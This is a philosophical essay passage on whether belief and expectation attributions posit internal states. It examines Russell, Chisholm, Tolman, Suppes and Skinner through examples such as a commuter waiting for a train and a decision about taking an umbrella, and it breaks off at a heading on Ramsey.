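# Belief and Expectation Attributions: Do They Posit Internal States?

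## What a belief attribution says, and what an internal state would add

A belief attribution is a statement that a person, animal or machine believes something, such as that the shop shuts at six or that there is a mouse behind the skirting board. Statements about what someone expects or wants work similarly, and people use all of them to explain and predict behaviour. Philosophers call this practice folk psychology, and they disagree about what its statements commit a speaker to. Some think the statements belong to a theory, as statements about genes or electrons do, and that the theory assumes something inside the believer that produces the behaviour. Others think they describe a pattern in what the believer does and would do, and can be true whatever is going on inside. The dispute long concerned people and animals, with thermostats and chess computers as test cases. Mandelbaum and Ballarini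 (2025) add in *Belief* that large language models may now count as believers on a wider range of theories than those simpler machines did.

Philosophers use "belief" in a weaker sense than ordinary English does, one that implies neither faith nor doubt. Mandelbaum and Ballarini point out that "I believe that..." often signals one or the other in everyday speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *Belief* (2006), describes belief as the attitude we have whenever we take something to be the case. One of its examples is the belief that a coffee mug is on the desk, which a person can hold without thinking about the mug.

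### One woman, one train

Ruth is standing on platform 2 at ten to nine in the morning. Why? Because she expects the 8.52 to Leeds.

That answer is an attribution with three parts: a subject (Ruth), an attitude (expecting) and a content, which is what she expects (that the 8.52 will stop here). A "that" clause usually gives the content. People can take different attitudes to the same content. The man next to Ruth may doubt that the 8.52 will stop here, and the station manager may merely hope that it will.

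An expectation also has a fulfilment condition, the state of affairs that would make it come true. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm wrote in *Perceiving* (1957) that for every expectancy, some possible state of affairs would fulfil it and another would frustrate it. From there he went on to test a definition of expectation as a bodily state. Ruth's expectation would be fulfilled if the 8.52 stopped at the platform and frustrated if it didn't. This condition involves a train and a platform, but not Ruth's eyes, ears or brain.

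Desires have conditions of this kind too, but with the opposite direction of fit. *Propositional Attitudes*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that a belief is supposed to fit the world, whereas the world is supposed to fit a desire. Expecting is like believing in this respect. If the 8.52 never comes, Ruth's expectation was wrong, but her desire to be in Leeds is unsatisfied rather than mistaken.

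An attribution can be true when its content is false. If the railway company withdrew the 8.52 last week, Ruth still expects it, and that is still why she is on the platform. In *Beliefs as Mental Sentences*, Stephen Stich (1983) distinguishes the whole "belief sentence" from the "content sentence" inside it, and points out that you cannot tell whether the first is true from whether the second is. He also notes that, at least on one reading, you cannot freely swap descriptions of the same thing within the content. Suppose instead that the 8.52 is running and Ruth's former husband is on it. She expects the 8.52, but it does not follow that she expects her former husband's train. If she did expect it under that description, she might well have gone home.

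So the content has to capture how Ruth takes things to be. Even then, the expectation alone does not explain why she is waiting. A man who lives across the road from the station expects the 8.52 every morning and stays in bed. Ruth is on the platform because she also wants to be in Leeds by ten and believes she won't be unless she catches this train. The philosopher Jerry Fodor set out the general pattern, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces. If someone wants P, believes that P will not happen unless Q does, and believes that she can bring Q about, then, other things being equal, she tries to bring Q about. If P is "Ruth is in Leeds by ten" and Q is "Ruth boards the 8.52", the pattern explains why she is on the platform. The phrase "other things being equal" allows for exceptions, such as Ruth fainting, a fire alarm going off, or a stronger desire leading her to do something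 else.

The same expectation can lead to different behaviour if the person's other attitudes change. If Ruth expects the 8.52 but wants to avoid a colleague who always takes it, she will go to the bus station instead. In the usual textbook example, someone who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella only if she also thinks that it will keep her dry and would rather not get wet. No particular behaviour is tied to a belief regardless of the person's other attitudes. Philosophers call this interdependence the holism of the mental, and it makes it hard to translate talk of belief into talk of behaviour one belief at a time.

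### What makes a posit explanatory

A posit is an unobserved thing that a theory assumes to explain what people observe. Mandelbaum and Ballarini describe beliefs as posits of both everyday and scientific explanation, but add that this does not show that beliefs exist. People once explained events by positing witches, and early chemists explained burning by positing phlogiston, a substance they thought escaped from things as they burned, but neither exists.

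A good posit has three features that phlogiston lacked. Investigators can identify it apart from the effect it explains, it has consequences beyond that effect, and it covers many cases. The gene is a good example, because biologists argued over it for decades before anyone knew that genes consist of DNA.

In 1866, Gregor Mendel reported that when he crossed yellow peas with green ones, the second generation had about three yellow peas for every green one. He supposed that each plant carries paired elements, which separate when the plant forms its germ cells. If two such pairs sort independently, a cross between yellow round peas and green wrinkled ones should give four kinds of peas in the second generation, in the ratio 9:3:3:1, and it does.

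The geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan (1917), in *The Theory of the Gene*, listed sceptics' complaints about the hypothesis of hereditary factors, among them that it "merely restates its facts as factors" and then juggles with numbers. He conceded that anyone who assumes enough factors can explain anything, and he called this the greatest danger of the method. Lewis (1998), in *Thomas Hunt Morgan and his legacy*, recalls that Morgan himself had once ridiculed explanations that kept adding hereditary factors with no way of finding out what those factors were.

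The evidence that changed his mind came mostly from fruit flies. His colleague Calvin Bridges crossed flies with pale "eosin" eyes to a red-eyed stock, and a much paler eye colour appeared in later generations. Bridges isolated the new type and showed that one specific gene made the difference, rather than just adding a factor to make the numbers fit. The gene passed from parent to offspring like any other. It had been in the red-eyed stock all along, but it has no visible effect there, so a fly could carry it without showing the colour it explained.

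Even better, the breeding ratios agreed with a different kind of evidence, the chromosomes. Some genes tend to be inherited together, and according to Lewis, Morgan's students had sorted the fly's genes into four such groups by 1914. The fly also has four pairs of chromosomes. In 1916, Bridges ruled out coincidence using flies whose sex chromosomes had separated irregularly.

The gene also had further consequences. The one that gives a fly white eyes also changes the solubility of its yellow body pigment and lowers its viability, and these effects appear together whenever a cross produces white-eyed flies. The same few assumptions also covered many cases, including peas, poultry, silkworm moths and flies, and they worked even in some cases where appearances were misleading. Morgan mentions at least three white races of fowl whose whiteness comes from different genes. If one gene can have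 several effects, and several genes can each produce the same effect, "gene" cannot just be another name for the trait.

Morgan, though, thought that Mendel's elements were justified before anyone could say what or where they were, simply because they allowed breeders to predict new combinations. By that standard, a posit can be justified by its predictions alone, which gives some support to the view that beliefs are good for prediction and that there is nothing further to find.

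### What an internal state would add

Here, an internal state is a condition inside a system that someone could in principle identify without first describing the behaviour it explains. If Ruth's expectation that the 8.52 to Leeds will come is such a state, a sufficiently good neuroscientist could find it while she sat in the waiting room, before she had done anything that looked like catching a train. The same state would help produce her "yes" when a stranger asks whether the Leeds train is due, her refusal to go for a coffee, and her surprise when the board shows "cancelled". Disabling it should change all of these responses together. People who say that Ruth expects the 8.52 have none of this information and do not seem to need it.

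Finding the right words in a person's head would not be enough to show that they are her beliefs. Stich imagines a tiny screen inside the skull that displays a sentence for each thing its owner believes. "There is an elephant in front of me" appears when an elephant comes into view and disappears when it leaves. If a surgeon could remove the screen without affecting the person's thoughts or behaviour, Stich says, we would treat the sentences as a by-product of the beliefs. We would see them differently if reasoning and action depended on what the screen displayed. Stich suggests testing this by covering one line and seeing whether an inference that needs it fails.

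The gene passed tests of roughly this kind. Whether beliefs and expectations can is much less clear, and two difficulties have shaped the argument.

One difficulty is the generality problem. Ruth may discover that her train has arrived by seeing its headlamps, hearing the brakes, feeling the platform shake, reading a text from a friend in the second carriage, or noticing that everyone else has picked up their bags. Indefinitely many sequences of stimuli can fulfil the same expectation, and no physical or sensory feature is common to them all. The 8.52 arrives in each of them, but to say so is to use the content of the expectation, which the description in terms of stimuli was supposed to replace.

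The other is the emptiness objection, which says that a belief attribution has no content independent of the behaviour it is said to explain. We know that Ruth expects a train because she is standing on the platform, and we explain why she is standing there by saying that she expects a train. If there is no more to it than that, the explanation is circular. It also looks suspiciously hard to refute. If Ruth walks off at 8.51, we can say that she stopped expecting the train or that she wanted something else more, and some such adjustment will always be available. Morgan's critics had made much the same objection to hereditary factors.

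### Meaning, truth and mechanism

People who argue about belief are often answering different questions. Some are asking what ordinary speakers mean by "believes", others what has to be the case for "Ruth expects the 8.52" to be true, and others what mechanism produces her waiting.

A less contentious example is "Corina runs a six-minute mile", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses to illustrate statements about dispositions. Any competent speaker knows what it means, and it can be true while Corina is asleep. It is true because she would run a mile in that time under certain conditions. Nobody doubts that a mechanism involving her heart, lungs and legs makes this possible, but the statement is not about that mechanism, and it could be just as true of a runner with a mechanical heart. "Corina has a stomach ulcer", by contrast, is true only if a particular thing is wrong in a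 particular place. A good part of the dispute over belief is about which of these two statements "Ruth expects the 8.52" resembles more.

Confusing the questions produces bad arguments on both sides. People have attributed beliefs for millennia without consulting neuroscience, even as opinions about what and where the mind is have changed. This tells us something about what the word "belief" means, but it does not show that beliefs are not brain states, just as the long history of talk about water before chemistry does not show that water is not H2O. Stich says that philosophers who claim beliefs are sentences in the brain are offering a hypothesis about the things the ordinary concept applies to, not analysing the concept itself. He adds that they still need to watch how people use the concept, or they may describe the wrong things. The opposite mistake is to infer what an attribution means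 from the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Something in Ruth's nervous system certainly keeps her on the platform, but it does not follow that her friends were talking about it when they said that she expected a train.

Four common positions in the literature mainly answer the question about truth. Representationalists hold that believing something means having an inner representation with that content that plays the right causal role, so Ruth expects the 8.52 only if something in her represents its coming and guides what she does. Dispositionalists hold that believing something means being disposed to act, and on some versions to think and feel, in the ways typical of that belief, whatever inner workings produce the disposition. Interpretationists hold that a system has certain beliefs if attributing them, along with suitable desires, predicts its behaviour well enough. This idea underlies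 the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the strategy of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. Eliminativists hold that folk psychology is a false theory and that there are no beliefs, so Ruth's presence on platform 2 needs some other explanation.

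## Defining expectation as a bodily state, 1921–1969

### Russell's passenger

Bertrand Russell, in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), tried to explain beliefs and expectations as combinations of things psychologists already talked about, chiefly images, sensations and feelings. On his account, a man who expects rain has images of it (its look, its wetness, its patter) and a feeling of expectation. A memory of yesterday's rain could involve the same images with a different feeling. The images must also be what the man expects, not just occur alongside the feeling, because people can remember one thing while idly considering another. Russell admitted that he could not analyse the feelings further, and he said little about the relation between the feeling and the images except that there must be one.

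Russell considered a simpler theory, on which believing something just means that the thought of it moves you to act. He rejected it partly because people believe many things, such as that Charles I was executed, that rarely move them to do anything. He also pointed out that expecting an egg for breakfast can have different effects from merely entertaining the possibility of one. If the two conditions were exactly alike, he argued, their effects would be too, so there must be some intrinsic difference between them. That seems right, and it gives some support to the view that expectations are inner states. But it doesn't show that the difference is a feeling, or that it is the same in everyone who expects an egg.

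Russell explained how an expectation comes true using the example of a passenger who goes to the station believing that there will be a train at a certain time, finds it, gets in and leaves on schedule. He first considered comparing the passenger's earlier image with the later sensation, but he could not see how anyone would check that the two were alike, so he turned to causes and effects. The train's arrival gives the passenger a "feeling of expectedness", connected with his memory of having expected it. It is better still if the expectation also led him to act suitably beforehand. Russell wrote that this whole experience may be defined as "constituting the truth of the expectation". Earlier in the book he had treated desire similarly, as a discomfort that keeps an animal active, and had identified its purpose with whatever ends the activity.

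Now suppose that the railway company has cancelled Ruth's 8.52 to Leeds, but the 8.22 to Leeds is half an hour late and arrives at exactly 8.52. Ruth gets on, feeling that everything is going as expected, and waiting on the platform has turned out to be the right thing to do. She has had the whole experience Russell describes, but her expectation was false. Conversely, the 8.52 might arrive in a strange new livery and surprise Ruth, even though her expectation was true. Russell's lecture also contains a formal definition of truth that doesn't involve feelings. It says that a true belief "points towards" a fact and a false one points away from it. That leaves the feeling as only a rough sign that an expectation has come true.

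Russell credited his friend Ludwig Wittgenstein with the idea of pointing. Wittgenstein later attacked the idea that satisfaction settles what someone wished for or expected. In *Philosophical Investigations*, published in 1953 after his death, he remarks that "I should like an apple" does not mean that an apple will get rid of my feeling of nonsatisfaction. A pear or a telephone call might do that. An event can end a wish without fulfilling it. Someone sent out for a yellow flower could not justify his choice by saying that, after he heard the order, this flower gave him a feeling of satisfaction. If I see a man pointing a gun and expect a bang, the bang itself fulfils my expectation, however I feel about it.

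The content of an expectation fixes in advance what would fulfil it, even though the event may never happen. Wittgenstein explains this by saying that "it is in language that an expectation and its fulfilment make contact". A man who expects a visitor walks up and down and looks at the clock, and this behaviour doesn't resemble a visitor coming through the door. But he can express his expectation by saying "he'll come in", and anyone can describe the event in much the same words. An expectation that p is the expectation that p would fulfil, and someone who doesn't know this hasn't learned to use the word "expect".

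The philosopher Tim Crane, in *Wittgenstein on intentionality and mental representation*, accepts this rule but thinks there is more to explain. In his example, he expects the postman to bring his mail. One postman brings it on Monday, and another brings it on Tuesday. The second is the local parson, who delivers letters to supplement his income. Both deliveries fulfil the same expectation, although Crane might be surprised to find the parson in his yard with a mailbag. Someone could fully understand the word "expect" without knowing that the parson's arrival would fulfil the expectation, because that depends on knowing who the postmen are. Crane thinks an expectation represents a type of event, and any event of that type fulfils it. He concedes that "representation" may be just another word for what needs explaining.

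### Why psychologists spoke of expectancy

Psychologists instead approached the subject through experiments on learning. Edward Tolman's *Habit Formation and Higher Mental Processes in Animals*, a review mainly of work from 1926, separated experiments on the relatively mechanical factors in learning from those that led to a "new nonmechanical envisagement" of it. The most famous experiment of the second kind used a banana and was published in 1928.

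Otto Tinklepaugh let a monkey watch while he put a piece of banana under one of two cups. He then raised a board to hide the cups and swapped the banana for a piece of lettuce behind it. When he let the monkey go, she ran to the correct cup, picked it up and reached for the food, but her hand dropped without touching it. Unless she was very hungry, she left the lettuce where it was. She looked around the cup and behind the board, examined the cup inside and out, and sometimes turned to the people in the room and shrieked at them. Yet monkeys in these experiments usually took lettuce when they had seen him hide lettuce. The lettuce alone therefore does not explain what she did, and an explanation has to mention the banana she had seen him hide.

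Tolman's laboratory at Berkeley got similar results with rats. In an experiment M. H. Elliott published in 1928, hungry rats learned to run through a maze to a box of bran mash, and they made fewer errors than rats that ran for sunflower seeds. On the tenth day Elliott gave the bran-mash rats sunflower seeds instead, and they began to make more errors than the rats that had received seeds all along. Both groups were now running for seeds, so the difference had to come from what the first group had found in the box before.

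In 1930, Tolman and Charles Honzik reported running three groups of hungry rats through a maze with fourteen choice points. One group found food at the end every day and steadily made fewer errors. Another never found any and improved only a little. The third found none until the eleventh day, and on the twelfth its errors fell sharply, to about the level of the first group. These rats must have learned a good deal about the maze during the first ten days, though their running hardly showed it. Tolman concluded that a rat learns what leads to what, and he described what it acquires as an expectation.

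Other psychologists accepted Tolman's observations of rats but disagreed with his account of expectation. Clark Hull, whose theory was the main rival to Tolman's, proposed that an animal approaching food already makes small parts of the movements it will make when it gets there, and that it feels them. An expectation could be a bodily state of this kind, which someone could in principle detect without first watching the animal reach the food.

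In *On a Distinction Between Hypothetical Constructs and Intervening Variables* (1948), Kenneth MacCorquodale and Meehl pointed out that psychologists were putting two different kinds of thing between stimulus and response. They illustrated the difference with electrical resistance and the electron. To state a wire's resistance is to state how much current a given voltage will produce in it. The electron is supposed to be an entity, and statements about it go beyond the observations that support them. MacCorquodale and Meehl proposed calling quantities like resistance "intervening variables" and posits like the electron "hypothetical constructs".

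Hull's "habit strength" shows how the distinction works. Leaving out the details of each function, his equation is:

habit strength = F(w) × G(t) × H(t′) × J(N)

Here w is the amount of reward, t is the delay before it, t′ is the time between stimulus and response, and N is the number of rewarded trials. An experimenter can measure all of these. A psychologist can multiply three of the terms together, give the result a new name and leave the fourth separate. MacCorquodale and Meehl count fifteen equivalent ways of grouping the terms like this. If the equation fits the data, habit strength "exists" in the trivial sense that the equation fits. But if "habit strength" also means some process in the nervous system, the equation could fit the data perfectly and the theory could still be false. Similarly, a physicist can start from small particles that obey the laws of mechanics and derive the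 law that a gas's pressure times its volume is constant (at a fixed temperature), but nobody can derive the particles from that law.

MacCorquodale and Meehl thought that Tolman's concepts were almost all intervening variables. On that reading, "the monkey expects banana" is a convenient way of saying that she watched banana go under the cup and will now take banana, refuse lettuce and search. Such an attribution may still have some factual content, even though it can seem open to the emptiness objection. Electric current deposits silver and deflects a needle, and MacCorquodale and Meehl observe that the agreement between these two ways of measuring it is a fact about the world rather than a definition. Similarly, the monkey might have refused the lettuce without searching, so it is a fact about her that she did both. If her expectation is instead a hypothetical construct, it is something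 that lasted in her while the board was up, and an investigator might one day find it or discover that there was no such thing. MacCorquodale and Meehl also ask that hypothetical constructs fit what is known in neighbouring sciences. Psychoanalysts' description of libido as a sort of fluid that can be dammed up fails this test, because the nervous system has no pipes that could carry such a fluid.

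Neither reading explains why this is an expectation of *banana*. Tinklepaugh knew what to call it because he had hidden the banana himself.

### Jones and his aunt

Chisholm came to expectation through the philosopher Franz Brentano's thesis that mental phenomena are directed at objects in a way that nothing merely physical is. For example, Diogenes could look for an honest man even if none existed, but he could sit in his tub only if there was a tub. Chisholm restated the thesis in terms of language, claiming that we never need "intentional" sentences, such as "Diogenes looked for an honest man", to describe anything nonpsychological. To describe believing, wanting or perceiving, he held, we need either intentional sentences or special terms that have no use elsewhere.

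Some apparent exceptions are easy to deal with. "The cash register knows that 7 and 5 are 12" sounds intentional, but we can rephrase it as "if you press the keys for 7 and 5, the machine produces a slip marked 12". "He takes it to be a deer" is harder to rephrase. Saying that the man's "perceptual environment is deer-inclusive" would introduce a term that nobody needs to describe rocks or weather, and that would itself need explaining.

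The way to refute Brentano would be to define one of these attitudes in ordinary physical or biological terms. Chisholm chose expectation because he thought it one of the simplest, and because a definition of "expects" might then be used to define "believes" and "assumes". His trial definition says that S expects an event E if and only if S is in a bodily state b that meets at least one of these conditions:

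- b would be fulfilled if and only if E occurred;
- b would be disrupted if and only if E did not occur.

"Fulfilled" and "disrupted" must be defined without reference to expectations. Chisholm suggested that "fulfilled" might mean reinforced, in the psychologist's sense, and that "disrupted" might mean thrown out of equilibrium, surprised or shocked. A dog that has heard a bell may be in a state that food would reinforce and that the absence of food would upset. Physiologists might be able to identify that state. Chisholm left this possibility open for dogs and for some of the simple expectancies of infants.

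For people, he thought, the definition fails in principle. Suppose Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within twenty-five minutes. According to the definition, he is in a bodily state that would be fulfilled if and only if he met her there in that time, or disrupted if and only if he did not. But if he meets her and takes her for someone else, the event has occurred without registering in him. And if he meets a stranger and takes her for his aunt, he is content even though the event has not occurred.

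Saying instead that Jones's state is fulfilled when he *takes* someone to be his aunt may describe him better, but it makes the definition circular, because "expects" was supposed to help define attitudes such as taking something to be so.

Allowing the word "takes" doesn't save the definition either. If Jones is at the railway station but believes he is at the bus terminal, meeting his aunt may surprise him, even though he expected to meet her at the railway station. If she fails to appear, he may feel that all is as it should be, since he didn't expect her at the bus terminal. So the definition also has to mention what he *believes* about where he is.

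Jones may also visit the station only briefly and not be much concerned about his aunt, in which case neither her arrival nor her absence could be counted on to reinforce or frustrate anything. We might require that he *looks for* her, but "looks for" is as intentional as "expects", since Diogenes could look for an honest man whether or not one existed. Even if Jones does look, he may find a chance at the station to satisfy some stronger desire and hardly notice whether she has arrived, so a further repair would have to cover what else he *wants*.

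Chisholm concluded that anyone who applies the definition to a case like this ends up using the intentional language that the definition was supposed to replace. He considered only one definition, and failing to repair it does not prove that no definition could work. He seems to have accepted this, since he says only that Brentano's thesis has "some justification" until someone carries out a better programme. The cases rule out defining "expects" first, on its own, and then building everything else on it, but they leave open whether one could define several mental terms together, as later philosophers tried to do.

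### The generality problem in both directions

The Jones case is a problem for Chisholm's definition because "fulfilled" can mean two things. Jones's expectation comes true if his aunt comes, but his bodily state settles down if he thinks she has come. The definition requires these always to happen together, and they do so reliably only when Jones is right about what is in front of him.

The generality problem can be stated exactly in terms of someone who expects that p and all the sequences of stimuli that could reach her senses before she decides whether p has happened.

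Many different sequences can lead to the same result, as with Ruth and her train. Jones may see his aunt's face, hear her voice or recognise her handwriting on a luggage label. No physical or sensory feature is shared by all and only the sequences that would satisfy him.

The same sequence of stimuli can also lead to different results, depending on what Jones takes the stimuli to be. He stops looking if he takes the woman in the green hat to be his aunt, but if he believes that his aunt is in mourning and would never wear green, he keeps looking over the woman's shoulder. Whether his expectation has come true may depend on something other than the stimuli and his beliefs about them, because his aunt might have a double who would produce exactly the same stimuli.

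A behaviourist cannot get round this by defining "Jones expects his aunt" with a list of the stimuli that would settle his present state, such as this face, that voice or a luggage label with this handwriting. The list would never be complete. Worse, most of its items would be wrong without a further condition. The label would settle Jones's state only if he believed that his aunt wrote it and was travelling with her luggage. It belongs on the list, and an equally visible advertisement for soap does not, only because it is a way of finding out that she has arrived. We need to know the content of the expectation before we can draw up the list, so we cannot use the list to define that content.

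Even rare mistakes pose a problem for defining content as whatever *usually* produces the response. Chisholm illustrates this with a similar proposal about words, on which "Hund" applies, for a German speaker named Karl, to the sort of thing that more often than not makes him willing to say "Hund". Suppose Karl has met only one fox in his life and took it for a dog. On this proposal, the fox would not count as a "Fuchs" in his sense of the word. If he believes in unicorns and once mistook a horse for one, his word "Einhorn" applies to that horse. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, whose account of meaning had prompted these examples, later conceded that the definition should use the word "believes".

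Appealing to an inner state does not solve the problem either. In 1947 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach suggested, in effect, that someone takes a thing to be a dog when he is in a bodily state that he is in whenever a dog stimulates his senses. Chisholm pointed out that being alive is such a state, so on this definition everyone alive is taking something to be a dog. Reichenbach tightened the definition to require all the neural properties that a person must have whenever a dog stimulates his senses. This excludes people who are merely alive and still allows someone to mistake a fox for a dog, but it means that nobody can ever see a dog and take it for something else, such as a fox.

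Suppose, though, that neuroscientists do much better than this and find a state in Jones's brain that is present whenever he expects his aunt and absent when he doesn't. That would be an internal state in the full sense, and a remarkable discovery. But what makes it an expectation of his *aunt*, rather than of a woman in a green hat or of the end of a dull afternoon? If we say that her arrival would fulfil it, we return to Chisholm's definition and its counterexamples. If we say that Jones has this state when he expects her, we have used the content to pick out the state. A geneticist who finds a gene for pale eyes doesn't have to answer this kind of question, because the gene isn't true or false and can't misrepresent one fly as another.

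These arguments show that researchers could find the brain state that constitutes an expectation and still not explain its content. They don't rule out that expectations are brain states.

### Suppes on the dog and the bell

In *Behaviorism*, the philosopher Patrick Suppes (1969) thought that Chisholm had made his task too easy in a separate attack on theories of signs. On these theories, the bell is a sign of food because it affects the dog in something like the way that food does. Chisholm asked which effects the two must share. If the bell need only share *some* effect with food, then every stimulus is a sign of every other, since they all cause neural activity. If it must have *all* the effects of food, then the dog must also eat the bell. And if it must have effects that only food can have, then only food can be a sign of food.

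Suppes objected that this leaves out learning, and that no science studies every effect of anything. A physicist who investigates a magnet ignores the shadow it casts on the bench. In the same way, a psychologist can choose one response, salivation, and follow it over a series of trials. Let R be the event that the dog salivates, US the arrival of food (psychologists call it the unconditioned stimulus) and CS the ringing of the bell (the conditioned stimulus), with a subscript for the number of the trial. The bell is a sign of food for the dog, after n trials, if four conditions hold:

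- Before any training, food makes the dog salivate: P(R₁ | US₁) ≈ 1.
- Before any training, the bell without food does not: P(R₁ | CS₁ and no US₁) ≈ 0.
- During training, bell and food come together and the dog salivates: for every trial m after the first and up to n, P(CSₘ and USₘ) ≈ 1 and P(Rₘ | CSₘ and USₘ) ≈ 1.
- After training, the bell alone makes the dog salivate: for every trial k after n, P(Rₖ | CSₖ and no USₖ) ≈ 1.

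The expression P(A | B) means the probability of A given B. For example, suppose a laboratory tests many similar hungry dogs. Before training, 98 per cent salivate at meat and 2 per cent at the bell. The bell and the meat are then presented together on thirty trials, and the dogs salivate on nearly all of them. Afterwards, 97 per cent salivate at the bell alone, so the bell has become a sign of food. The lamp over the bench isn't a sign of food, because the dogs don't salivate at it by itself. One familiar food isn't a sign of another either, because a dog that knows both foods will have salivated at each of them before the experiment began. The conditions don't require the dogs to eat the bell, and they don't mention what a dog believes, expects or takes anything to be.

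This definition answers Chisholm's dilemma about signs, but it needs some adjustment. Dogs stop salivating if the bell keeps ringing and no food comes, so the last condition can hold only for a while. Suppes called the definition "partially schematic" and saw no difficulty in filling it out.

It is less clear whether the definition settles what the bell is a sign of. Suppose the dog's meat has always come through a hatch that clicks, so the dog already salivates at the click. In training, the bell comes with the click and the meat together. All four conditions are then true of the bell and the meat, but also of the bell and the click, so it is unclear whether the dog expects meat or a click. An experimenter could test this by silencing the hatch or leaving out the meat and watching for surprise, much as Tinklepaugh did with his lettuce. For a dog, a few such tests may well be enough, and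 there may be no further fact about what it expects.

Jones's case differs from the dog's. Suppose he expects his aunt because a postcard said she would be on the 3.40. He had never seen this postcard before, so there was no series of trials in which it arrived together with his aunt. Chisholm had already made this point against a similar definition by the psychologist Charles Osgood, which required the subject to have met the thing signified. Chisholm had never seen the President of the United States, so on that definition no announcement could have signified to him that the President was about to arrive. Jones also has no single response that corresponds to the dog's salivation, because what he does about the postcard depends on his other beliefs and desires.

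Suppes saw no puzzle in describing the dog's belief either as about the bell or as about sound waves of a certain frequency, because the dog has no language. Human beings, however, encode their beliefs in signs, so he thought a full account must describe the encoding as well as the event that the belief is about. He compared this to a computer that checks a sentence against the information in its memory. What the computer "believes" depends on what it has stored, whether or not that information is correct. Suppes even claimed that nobody can have a belief without some specific encoding.

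This is a surprising conclusion for a behaviourist. If Jones's expectation depends on a code inside him, then it depends on an internal state with a content, and how the code gets that content needs an explanation. Suppes proposed to use Alfred Tarski's definition of truth, which was made for the formal languages of logic and mathematics. That definition gives the conditions under which a sentence is true once we know what its words refer to. It doesn't explain what makes a piece of Jones's code refer to his aunt, which was the original question. Suppes said that his brief remarks did not solve the puzzles about belief sentences, though he thought they pointed in the right direction.

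His other reply to Chisholm, which does not depend on any definition of belief, was that a new science need not define the terms of the old one. Aristotle distinguished natural motion, like that of a falling stone, from violent motion, like that of a thrown stone. Newton's theory has no clear equivalent of the distinction, and no physicist thinks Newton should have supplied one first. Suppes also pointed to the mathematical theory of partial belief, which people had developed without worrying about Brentano. Studies of betting, in the laboratory and at the racetrack, had shown that most people underestimate high probabilities and overestimate low ones. He thought this was an important finding about what people believe, and that it did not depend on any intentional notions.

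The example depends on them a little more than Suppes suggests. To infer from a man's bet how likely he thinks a horse is to win, we have to assume that he knows which horse he is backing and wants to win money. If he has misread the card, his bet reflects how likely he thinks a different horse is to win. The same problem arose with Jones and the bus terminal, although a good experimenter can make such mistakes rare.

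The general argument is stronger. Even a proof that "expects" cannot be defined in behavioural terms would not show that psychologists need the word, and Chisholm's examples don't show that they do. But Newton could leave natural motion undefined because his theory predicted how stones fall better than Aristotle's did. Suppes's conditions let us predict that the dog will salivate when the bell rings, but not where Jones will be at 3.40. Jones's neighbour, who has read the postcard and knows that Jones is fond of his aunt, has a fairly good idea of where he will be.

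## The charge that belief explanations are empty, 1949–1963

Jones's neighbour has read the postcard before she sees him set off for the station, so she has grounds other than his trip for thinking that he expects his aunt. Often, though, people's only evidence for a belief is the act they want to explain. The emptiness objection applies in those cases, and it is fair to ask what an explanation by belief then adds.

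### Skinner on eating and hunger

The psychologist B. F. Skinner thought that explaining behavior by an inner state added very little. In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953) he wrote that "He eats" and "He is hungry" describe a single set of facts, as do "He smokes a great deal" and "He has the smoking habit". He thought explaining one by the other was dangerous because people then suppose they have found the cause and stop looking. He was also suspicious of how easily an inner cause turns out to have "just the properties needed to account for the behavior".

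Some of his examples are better than others. "He has the smoking habit" adds little to "he smokes a great deal". But a man may be hungry and not eat because he is fasting or the shops are shut, and he may eat only to be polite. Skinner's complaint is fair when eating is the only evidence of hunger, and it weakens as other evidence comes in.

Skinner's main objection to inner explanations was that they are irrelevant to a "functional analysis", which traces behaviour to conditions outside the animal. He did not object to them as such, though he thought that events inside an animal are hard to observe and so easy to invent without fear of contradiction. If you want an animal to drink, being told to make it thirsty doesn't help unless you are also told how. Once you know how (by keeping water from it for a day, say), you can trace the drinking directly to the lack of water and leave out the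 thirst.

This works well for one cause and one effect. But suppose that a salty meal and a day without water each make a rat drink more, press a lever for water more often and accept water that tastes bitter. If both treatments work through one state of thirst, then a salty meal that makes the rat drink as much as a day without water does should also make it press the lever as often. Someone who only lists which treatment leads to which response has no reason to expect that. If the prediction failed, "thirst" would name more than one thing. Similarly, if a telephone call from Jones's aunt would have affected where he goes at 3.40 about as much as her postcard did, it should also have affected which cake he buys about as much.

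### One umbrella and two unknowns

Beliefs raise a difficulty that hunger doesn't, because what someone does depends on her beliefs and desires together. If we can assign her any desires we like, almost any act will fit almost any belief.

Ruth, who catches the 8.52 to Leeds, is deciding whether to take an umbrella. Let the bother of carrying it cost her 1, and let getting wet cost her *u* in the same units. Her degree of belief that it will rain is *p*, a number between 0 (certain that it won't) and 1 (certain that it will). The umbrella will keep her dry, and without it her expected cost is *p* × *u*. So she takes the umbrella when

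*p* × *u* > 1.

A neighbour who sees Ruth leave with her umbrella learns only that *p* × *u* is greater than 1, where *p* is how likely she thinks rain is and *u* is how much she dislikes getting wet. She might think rain is likely (*p* = 0.8) and mildly dislike getting wet (*u* = 2), or think it unlikely (*p* = 0.2) but be wearing suede shoes (*u* = 8). The product is 1.6 either way. Even if she thinks the chance of rain is one in a hundred, she will take the umbrella if *u* is greater than 100. If she leaves it at home, the neighbour can say that she is almost sure of rain (*p* = 0.95) but hardly minds getting wet (*u* = 1).

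More observations of the same kind don't help much. The neighbour could offer Ruth heavier and heavier umbrellas until she refuses one. If she refuses when the bother reaches 1.6, he knows that *p* × *u* is 1.6, but he still doesn't know either number. If he assumes she carries an umbrella only to keep dry, he can rule out *p* = 0, since no dislike of rain would then make it worth carrying. But Ruth might be certain of a dry day and take the umbrella because a colleague in Leeds owns it and wants it back.

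We can work out *p* and *u* separately by offering Ruth a ticket that pays £10 if it rains today and nothing if it doesn't. If the most she will pay for it is £2, then *p* = 2/10 = 0.2 and *u* = 1.6/0.2 = 8. If she will pay up to £8, then *p* = 0.8 and *u* = 2.

Ruth's degree of belief now affects her other choices too. Suppose she has washing on the line, and bringing it in takes 3 units of effort, while washing it again after a shower of rain takes 5. If *p* is 0.2, leaving it out has an expected effort of 0.2 × 5 = 1, so she should leave it. If *p* is 0.8, the expected effort is 4, so she should bring it in. Her choice about the umbrella fitted both degrees of belief, but her choice about the washing fits only one. (Researchers have recently fitted one belief to many answers from a language model in a similar way.) The neighbour can still defend a wrong guess by attributing some odd attitude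 to laundry to Ruth, but that attitude will then have to fit whatever else she does.

### Ramsey's way of measuring belief

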